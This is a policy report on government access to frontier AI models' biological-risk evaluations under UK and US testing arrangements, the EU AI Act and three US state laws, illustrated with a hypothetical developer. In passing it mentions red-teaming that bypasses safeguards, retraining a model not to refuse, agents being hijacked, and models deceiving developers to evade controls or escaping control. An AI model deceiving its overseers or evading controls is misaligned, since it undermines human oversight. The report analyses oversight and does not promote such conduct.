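In October the government announced another £120 million for UK AISI's testing and research, Eastern Eye reports, about twice the institute's annual budget, judging by the Associated Press's comparison with CAISI. The money does not give UK AISI a right to access the models, and its effect will depend on how many years it has to cover and how much goes to biology.

The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government has not given it the job of testing frontier models before release. A further £65 million will pay for biological surveillance and countermeasures outside the lab, according to WAM's *UK to invest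 £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

OpenAI has promised the lab £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of this is cash. Google DeepMind will join research projects and may also provide access. The government named no director, site or start date when it announced the lab.

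The lab could still make the country safer if a model helped someone start an outbreak, because faster detection and treatment are useful whatever the cause. Its scientists may also learn much about what the models can do in biology. But they will be using the models to build defences, and the companies provide access for that purpose. If the government later asked the lab to judge whether those companies' models were safe, the government would need to address the lab's dependence on the companies' credits.

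### Testing with other governments

Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share research, staff and access to models, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Late that year their institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, covering biology among other subjects both times. For the published biological results, the institutes used LAB-Bench, the older set of research questions, and examined how the models performed with software for analysing biological data. These results provide useful evidence about ordinary laboratory research but little about whether a novice could make a weapon.

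CAISI and UK AISI divided the work of testing ChatGPT agent in 2025. CAISI looked for ways to hijack the agent, a cybersecurity problem, while UK AISI tried to bypass the biological safeguards. This saves time, but it means only one government's experts judge each result.

A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first three joint exercises, up to July 2025, covered subjects such as general knowledge, performance in different languages, fraud, leaks of private information and cybersecurity. None tested whether models could help with biological weapons. The exercises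 mainly helped members learn why two institutes can get different scores from the same model. Members would need to understand this before relying on each other's biological results.

Several things make sensitive results hard to share. An institute may have promised the developer confidentiality under an agreement that doesn't cover partners abroad. Tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons programmes are restricted to people with the right clearances. Sharing a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has fixed it, and secret test questions lose their value if they leak. The September episode added a political obstacle, since even a close ally could lose access to the model itself.

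Methods are easier to share. UK AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, as open source, and several other national institutes use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Two governments could run the same kind of biological test on their own computers and exchange only their conclusions. The developer would still have to give both governments the same version of the model.

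## What the European Union can compel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer that refuses to give it access to a model, whereas American and British government testers get privileged access only if the developer agrees. The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its AI Office uses them to supervise what the Act calls providers, the companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based.

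The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its press release for that date, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address.

### Which models face the strictest duties

Larch, the invented company that disagreed with its home country's virologists, is planning a new model that it wants to sell in the EU. The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines this as a risk that arises from the capabilities of the most powerful models and can spread at scale. Such a risk affects the EU market significantly, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm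 public health, safety or other public interests.

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes a systemic risk when a company uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train a model, though this threshold is under review. The duties can therefore apply to Larch without anyone showing that its model is dangerous. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, Larch must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, so the duty to notify can arise before training ends.

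The notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so the Commission learns that a powerful model is coming but not its virology scores. Larch can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but the duties apply unless the Commission is convinced.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Larch could ask it to reconsider after six months if there were new reasons. The Commission could use this power on some of the small specialised models that matter for biology. But a model that produces only DNA sequences would probably fall outside these rules, because under the Commission's guidelines a model is general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language.

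### A duty to test, without a pass mark

Under Article 55, Larch must evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Larch must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack or theft.

These duties apply regardless of Larch's own safety framework. The article does not mention biology, name a test or give a score at which a model becomes too dangerous. Larch could present a virology question set as the state of the art, and a critic could object that it shows little about what novices can do in a laboratory. Larch also does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

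### What the Code of Practice asks about biology

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Independent experts wrote it, the Commission published it in July 2025, and signing is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A signatory must therefore assess biological risk even if it built its model for writing software.

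If Larch signs, it has to write risk scenarios describing how its model could contribute to harm. One might involve a novice who uses the model to correct failed cell cultures, and another might involve a trained team that wants to modify a known virus. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says signatories decide how many scenarios they need and how detailed to make them.

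Larch then tests the model against these scenarios. The methods listed in the Code include question sets, red-teaming, studies of human uplift, and proxy tests where the real content is too sensitive. Larch combines the results with outside evidence to estimate, in numbers or words, how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code doesn't specify how much weight to give a laboratory trial relative to a question set, so two companies could follow it and produce evidence of very different quality.

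Larch must also define in advance how much risk it will accept. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that Larch's models have not yet reached. It also calls for a safety margin, because testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability and users may get around its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, Larch must reduce it before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or restricting use.

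Larch sets its own tiers, so another signatory could reach the opposite decision from the same virology results. CSET argues that fixing the criteria beforehand at least stops a company from adjusting them to suit a particular launch. Companies can still revise their frameworks, as Anthropic did with CB-2, but signatories must record the reasons for each revision and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

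### The Model Report and outside testers

Before releasing the model, Larch sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. It covers the risks Larch identified, its analysis of them, the safeguards and any external evaluations. Larch must also justify its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. For biology, such a report could be much more informative than a system card, because a company can tell a regulator things in confidence that would help an attacker if published. How much detail companies include is not public.

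Outsiders may never see even a summary. CSET objects that signatories must publish one only if a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The Code also calls for independent external evaluation of the model, with two main exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks are already known to be acceptable. Larch therefore need not repeat a biological red-team exercise for a minor update, although it makes the comparison itself. The second applies if Larch searches early for a qualified evaluator and finds none. Larch must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This could happen often in biology, because few organisations have both the expertise and the security needed.

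After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They must publish how they choose evaluators and must not retaliate against testing done in good faith. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days, but a signatory can ask for a longer delay if publication would increase a systemic risk. These terms would give an organisation like SecureBio a stronger claim to access than a purely private arrangement would, but the developer would still choose which evaluators get access.

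### Who signed, and what refusing changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the Code's signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers biology. Its public framework still contains no biological threshold, although the Code calls for measurable tiers. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI has given the AI Office more detail privately or is falling short of the Code.

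Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His objection about scope has some basis, since Article 55 contains nothing about free access for outside researchers. But the article requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and a company can meet this requirement by means other than the Code.

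A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act as a signatory, and the Commission has the same powers over both. *Article 55* requires a company that doesn't sign to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Signatories can expect less administrative work and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). CSET describes this benefit as a "presumption of conformity", but the Act reserves that status for companies that comply with European harmonised standards.

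Signing may matter most for how the AI Office gets information. Signatories send Model Reports without being asked, whereas the AI Office may have to request the equivalent from Meta. Meta would then have to explain why its methods are adequate. For example, it might have to defend a release standard that requires a model to refuse or safely answer 80% of a set of sensitive biological requests.

### From an alert to a demand for documents

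Suppose Larch signs the Code, sends in a reassuring Model Report and releases the model. A university then publishes a trial in which novices did far better with the model than with the internet alone. The Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can bring such evidence to its attention.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. At least a simple majority of members must support it, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 people on a full panel.

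Article 90 gives Larch no right to respond before the panel sends its alert, but an alert imposes no obligations on the company. An alert allows the Commission to use its other powers but does not require the Commission to do so. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about AI systems escaping control, model monitoring and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Biology was not among the listed subjects.

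The Commission can also request information without an alert. *Article 91* of the Act covers the documents that Larch has to keep under the Act and any further information the Commission needs to assess whether Larch is complying. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information for the panel's own work. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. Larch can give reasons for needing more time, and the Act protects its trade secrets.

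The Commission could use this power to learn about the doubts of Larch's home institute. It could ask Larch for every outside assessment of the model's biological abilities, including the institute's findings, and for the data behind Larch's own trial, such as how many people took part and what resources the control group had. Larch might object that some findings were classified or belonged to another government, and Article 91 has no rule for resolving such a conflict.

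### Testing the model itself

If Larch's documents don't show whether it is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office can then carry out the evaluation itself or have the Commission appoint independent experts to do it.

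The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the regulation, the Commission can demand the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and access to the computers that run it. The access can extend to every level available to Larch's employees, and Larch must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

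The regulation doesn't mention helpful-only models, but its wording seems broad enough to cover one that Larch's own staff use. Access to that model would let the Commission measure biological ability without the safeguards. If Larch had no such version, experts with the weights could try to train the model not to refuse. Larch might argue that the result was no longer the model it had released, so the Commission's right to a helpful-only version is less certain than its right to the weights.

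The Commission can also make Larch switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, if this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This is particularly useful for biology, because the testers could then use secret questions, or questions based on sensitive knowledge of weapons, without revealing them to the company.

Larch can submit a reasoned objection to the Commission's choice of experts, but it can't veto it. When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with Larch or other providers in at least the previous 12 months. This rule could make it harder to appoint biosecurity organisations that have recently tested models for developers. The experts must also keep what they learn confidential and have suitable security.

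The Commission's legal right to weights is stronger than anything CAISI or UK AISI has, but it still needs people and equipment to use that right. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In September 2026, etailment, citing the German technology publication Heise, reported that the Commission was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. The Commission gave no details, and no public evidence shows that these environments can handle biological tests. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced any Article 92 evaluation.

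### Safeguards, restrictions and recalls

If the AI Office's experts confirmed the university's finding and showed that Larch's refusals are easy to get past, the Commission could require Larch to reduce the risk, for instance with stronger classifiers. The European Commission's *Article 93* makes this power conditional on an Article 92 evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Neither the university's trial nor a warning from UK AISI would be enough on its own.

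The same article lets the Commission require Larch to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The text requires only that these much stronger steps be necessary and appropriate. Larch could try to avoid them by offering safeguards during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office. If the Commission accepted the offer, it could make the safeguards binding and close the matter. The Act calls the Commission's demands requests, but the Commission can fine a company that does not comply.

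The Commission can ask a provider to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the representatives of companies from outside the EU. The provision oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate and mitigate systemic risks. If Larch's biological tests were simply poor, the Commission could not clearly use this power to order better ones. It could still test the model itself or fine Larch for breaking Article 55. The threat of a fine might well persuade Larch to improve the tests, but this would be less direct than an order.

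The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in an emergency, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health and initial evidence that the company has infringed the Act. To act on an alarming test result, it would therefore also need initial evidence that Larch had broken a rule, such as its duty to mitigate the risk. Articles 92, 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a company might ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the Commission could create this power in a procedural regulation.

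On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering questions about OpenAI's agents, not biological risk.

### How large a fine could be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larch had a turnover of €4 billion, the maximum would be €120 million. If its turnover were €200 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3% would be only €6 million. The 3% limit is the higher of the two when turnover exceeds €500 million.

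The maximum would be much higher if Larch belonged to a large group. *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, reads the rule as referring to the whole group's turnover. On that reading, a parent group with a turnover of €60 billion would raise Larch's maximum fine to €1.8 billion.

The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, failing to answer an information request, refusing access to a model or failing to comply with a measure under Article 93. To fine Larch, it must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is the same in each case, so a provider can be fined as much for withholding a bad biological result as for failing to act on one. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. It must also consider any commitments the company made under the Code, which may give signatories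 another advantage over companies that refused to sign.

Before fining Larch, the Commission would have to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. Larch's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally examine the complete file under confidentiality rules. If the Commission imposed a fine, the Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the infringement to impose a fine. Investigative steps can restart that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the matter spends in court.

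These safeguards protect companies from hasty decisions, but they also mean that a fine is a slow way to respond to a dangerous model. If the concern is that someone could use the model to plan an attack next month, the interim measures matter more than a fine.

### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while a legal article carried by Mondaq (2026) dates them to 29 August.

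The first requests can't have been sent on the later date. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already been sent them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Both reports fit 24 August, a Monday. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published the post on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

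There was also confusion over whether companies had to answer. Mätzler says the documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to the Mondaq article, a company can decline a simple request about an AI system (a product built on a model) if the request falls under Article 75. But requests about general-purpose models fall under Article 91, which requires the provider to "supply the information requested" and makes no exception for simple requests. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. The companies therefore had to answer the questions about their models, despite the title.

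According to the Mondaq article, one set of requests dealt with copyright and training data and the other with safety and security. The safety questions concerned four subjects:

- how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models
- what access they give external evaluators
- how they follow up those evaluators' safety recommendations
- how they monitor models after release

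Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* also describes the last three subjects and the question about theft. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

The Commission has not published the questions or a list of recipients, and the reports differ on how many of the 30 or more companies were asked about each subject. Arab 48 reports that some Chinese companies were among the recipients. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. A request for information does not mean a company has broken the law.

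### What the EU has demanded about biology

The EU has broader powers to obtain biological test results than any public body in the United States or Britain, though some US states also compel disclosure by requiring developers to report on catastrophic risks. The table compares the Commission's powers with their known use.

| Source of information or control | What it could provide on biology | Known use by early December 2026 |
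|---|---|---|
| Model Reports under the Code | Test results and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Part of signatories' routine duties; contents confidential |
| Information requests, Article 91 | Trial data and outside evaluators' findings | Sent in August on security, external evaluation, monitoring and copyright |
| Commission evaluation, Article 92 | An independent test with deep access to the model | None announced; test environments in development |
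| Measures, Article 93 | New safeguards, restrictions, withdrawal or recall | None announced |
| Fines, Article 101 | A penalty for weak testing, poor safeguards or withheld results | None announced |

No public evidence shows that the Commission has specifically demanded biological results. The extra questions on Article 55 might have covered them, and an honest answer about evaluators' recommendations could include a biological finding. For example, if OpenAI received the safety questions, it might have had to describe what UK AISI found when it tested the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the questions or the replies.

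Biology does not seem to be the Commission's most urgent concern. Virkkunen said in October that the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now and described the use of AI to develop biological weapons as a more serious future danger, according to the Swiss financial news site cash.ch. The focus on cybersecurity is understandable after a summer in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems. But if the Commission waits for a biological incident before asking detailed questions, it will lose much of the benefit of being able to ask them in advance.

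Under existing law, the Commission could ask each provider of a model with systemic risk for its latest biological evaluations, including tests of the model without safeguards and reports from outside evaluators. It could also ask whether anyone inside the company had disagreed with the conclusion. Employees can also report such a disagreement themselves through a secure whistleblower tool, which the AI Office launched when its enforcement powers took effect.

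## What US state laws require developers to disclose and have audited

Three US states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and all three name biological weapons. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the main Illinois duties start a year later. No state office will have the European Commission's power to demand a model's weights or order a model off the market. The state laws mostly require developers to publish what they used to publish voluntarily.

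### Which developers and which risks

The laws share most of their wording. New York rewrote its act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), and Illinois borrowed many of its core obligations from both states (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian text, which defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each model, report serious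 incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws mention only large developers.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of three ways, and the one relevant to this report is giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a CBRN weapon.

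The definition excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could use this exclusion to discount a model that merely repeats a published protocol. The exclusion would be harder to apply to a model that diagnoses why a particular user's cell culture keeps dying, because no website contains that answer. The laws don't specify how much help counts as material or what to compare it with, so developers still choose their own baselines.

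The table shows where the three laws differ most. The New York column is based on the amended act, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), and the Illinois column is based on the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties in January 2028 |
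| State office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
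| Protection for staff who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the state attorney general can sue for state penalties. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company classified as large, while the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of annual revenue.

### Publishing a framework, reporting tests, handing over results

Press accounts tend to merge three different duties. For example, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Johnson's CalMatters summary from before the governor signed SB 53, said the bill required companies to test whether their models could enable biological attacks. The enacted law works less directly.

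The law first requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it uses third parties. The law does not specify any biological tests, but a company is legally required to run the ones its framework promises, whether that is a laboratory trial or only a set of virology questions. New York's wording is slightly stricter, because a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject.

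xAI's current framework shows how much this leaves open, since it states no biological threshold. A critic could argue that it falls short of California's clause on thresholds. xAI could reply that the clause only requires it to describe its approach.

Second, large developers must publish a report on each new model no later than its release, summarizing their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as this report. Under this rule, Google could not lawfully release a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its card. A release labeled experimental would be exempt only if its main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. The laws set no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries. Illinois requires a machine-readable format, which helps readers compare companies' claims but not verify them.

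None of the laws contains the third kind of duty, which would require developers to hand over their full results. The table lists the relevant clause in each law and the information about biology it would yield.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | What it yields on biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | 22757.12(a) | 1421(1) | 10(a) | The company's thresholds and general approach to testing |
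| Publish a report on each new model | 22757.12(c) | 1421(3) | 10(c) | Summaries of assessments and results |
| Send the state summaries on internal use | 22757.12(d) | 1422(2) | 10(e) | A confidential summary of biological risk from internal use, if the company assessed it |
| Report critical safety incidents | 22757.13(c) | 1422(3) | 15(c) | Mainly accounts of harm that has already happened |
| Commission an audit | None | None | 10(d) | A redacted report on compliance |
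| Give the state full test results | None | None | None | Nothing |
| Let the state test the model | None | None | None | Nothing |

The confidential summaries come closest to giving officials information the public doesn't see. Large developers normally send them every three months, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. But they cover only the risk from a company's own use of its models, such as a model escaping its controls or an employee misusing it. To learn about the risk that a customer will use a released model to make a weapon, the state relies on the same published report as everyone else.

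The incident clauses don't fill this gap. A critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or other catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Neither an alarming virology score nor a blocked attempt to misuse a model counts as an incident, so a company that caught scientists using its model for weapons research would not have to report it under these clauses.

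Section 1429 lets New York's office write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would help safety and transparency. The office could therefore propose, without a new statute, that companies send it their full biological evaluations in confidence. A developer might object that the legislature chose summaries and that the section's examples are milder, such as sending frameworks to the office. This is still the clearest route in any of the three laws to the results themselves, though it would not give the office access to a model.

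### One finding, a week before release

Larch, the hypothetical developer from the European example, plans to release a model on 20 March 2028, when all duties under the three laws will be in effect. On 13 March, Larch finds in its own trial that novices recover a virus far more often with the model than with the internet alone. The result crosses Larch's biological threshold.

Larch does not have to tell any of the three states that day, because nobody has been hurt and so there is no incident to report. If Larch's staff already use the model and the company has assessed the biological risk from that use, the finding might appear in its next quarterly summaries, but these could arrive weeks after the release.

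The finding still has legal consequences because Larch's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model above the threshold. All three laws require Larch to follow its framework, so releasing the model without those safeguards could lead to a penalty in each state. Under a voluntary policy, Larch would have risked only criticism.

Larch could also change the framework. The laws give a company up to 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so Larch could apparently raise the threshold on 14 March, release the model on 20 March and explain the change in April. The ban on misleading statements limits how Larch could describe the model in the meantime, but Larch would not need any state's approval for the new threshold.

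Larch must publish its summary on release day. Leaving out the trial's result would probably be misleading, although the laws excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Larch may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It could reasonably redact which mistakes the model corrected, because those details would help an attacker. It might also try to redact the size of the effect as a trade secret.

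Larch must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. No office reviews redactions before publication. An attorney general who sued Larch could ask a court to order it to produce the unredacted version, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

An employee might provide that reason. California and Illinois forbid a developer to retaliate against staff responsible for managing these risks for telling the attorney general that they reasonably believe the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The scientist who ran Larch's trial could therefore send a warning on 14 March with this protection. Because it covers employees, it might not help an outside evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement. New York's final act has no equivalent, though other employment laws may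 apply.

An attorney general who received the warning could investigate and later seek a penalty. None of the three laws lets a state delay the release because of the trial's results.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor first signed also required an annual audit, with a report to a state agency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version dropped the audit and the whistleblower protections.

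In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but payment cannot depend on the result. An auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, but the law does not require any of those people to know biology.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send that version to the state.

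Officials can ask for the report, but again with redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests. The drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, but no clause requires a company to provide it.

The auditor mostly checks whether a developer followed its own framework. If the developer promised a red-team exercise with ten biologists, the auditor can confirm that it took place and that the results reached the executives who approved the release. The auditor does not have to judge whether ten biologists were enough or whether the developer set its threshold at a sensible level.

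The auditor also checks the truth of Larch's biological claims indirectly, because the audit covers all of Section 10, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Larch's card reported no meaningful uplift and the full trial data showed a large one, the auditor should report a violation. This check compares the company's public claims with its own files, so it would not catch a weak test that Larch reported honestly.

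The auditor might have to run a better test to discover that the original was weak. The law grants access to "materials" and does not mention the model. An auditor could argue that access to a helpful-only version of the model was reasonably necessary for the audit, but a developer could refuse, and it is unclear from the text who would be right.

### California's voluntary verifiers

California took a different approach to outside checks with SB 813, approved on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations under the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency will set requirements for these organisations' expertise, methods and independence, and working groups will help to identify safety standards. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify organisations,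 according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the senator's website.

California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill's earlier June text, gives the bill's subject as a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The final law's title mentions only the verification organisations.

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The law does not require anyone to commission an audit, but the register should make it easier for developers to find auditors who meet these standards and harder for unqualified firms to pass as qualified.

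The scope of the verifiers' assessments is not yet clear. CIO Dive says they will assess models for compliance with state law, which would resemble the Illinois audit. Another article on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website says they will assess the risk that models pose. In that case, a verifier could run its own virology tests and contradict the developer, which an Illinois auditor has no clear right to do. Much depends on whether the working groups adopt standards for biological tests and whether enough organisations can carry them out.

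A developer can decline to use a verifier, but SB 53 requires large developers to summarise, in their report on each new model, how far third-party evaluators were involved. If a company kept every certified organisation away from its biological tests, its published report would have to reflect that.

### Who wanted these laws, and who objected

The Illinois bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, saying governments built safeguards for them rather than banning them or leaving them alone. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports. Their support weakens the claim that audits are unworkable, although it may also reflect how much of the content the companies still control.

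*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce its law. This criticism is strong for biology, because journalists cannot see the results that a company summarised or redacted. The Illinois audit partly addresses it by giving one outsider the unredacted files each year.

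Another weakness is that companies set their own standards. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), introduced in May, would require the state office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. The office could, for instance, specify what evidence a company needs before it declares a model below its biological threshold. The bill was referred to a Senate committee. Until this bill or a similar one passes, companies can lawfully adopt lenient frameworks.

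Opponents in the industry mostly worry about burdens and conflicting rules. TechNet, a trade group, opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have effectively created a national standard. The second view fits the biological provisions better, because a company can use one definition of catastrophic risk and one system card in all three states. The laws differ mainly in deadlines, fees and the audit.

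### Federal pre-emption

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Jones Walker. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to take control of AI regulation from the states. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws but had not done so for frontier AI by early December 2026. The administration could still challenge a state law in court.

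SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could matter for biology if a company's agreement with CAISI counted as a contract and barred the company from describing what federal testers had found.

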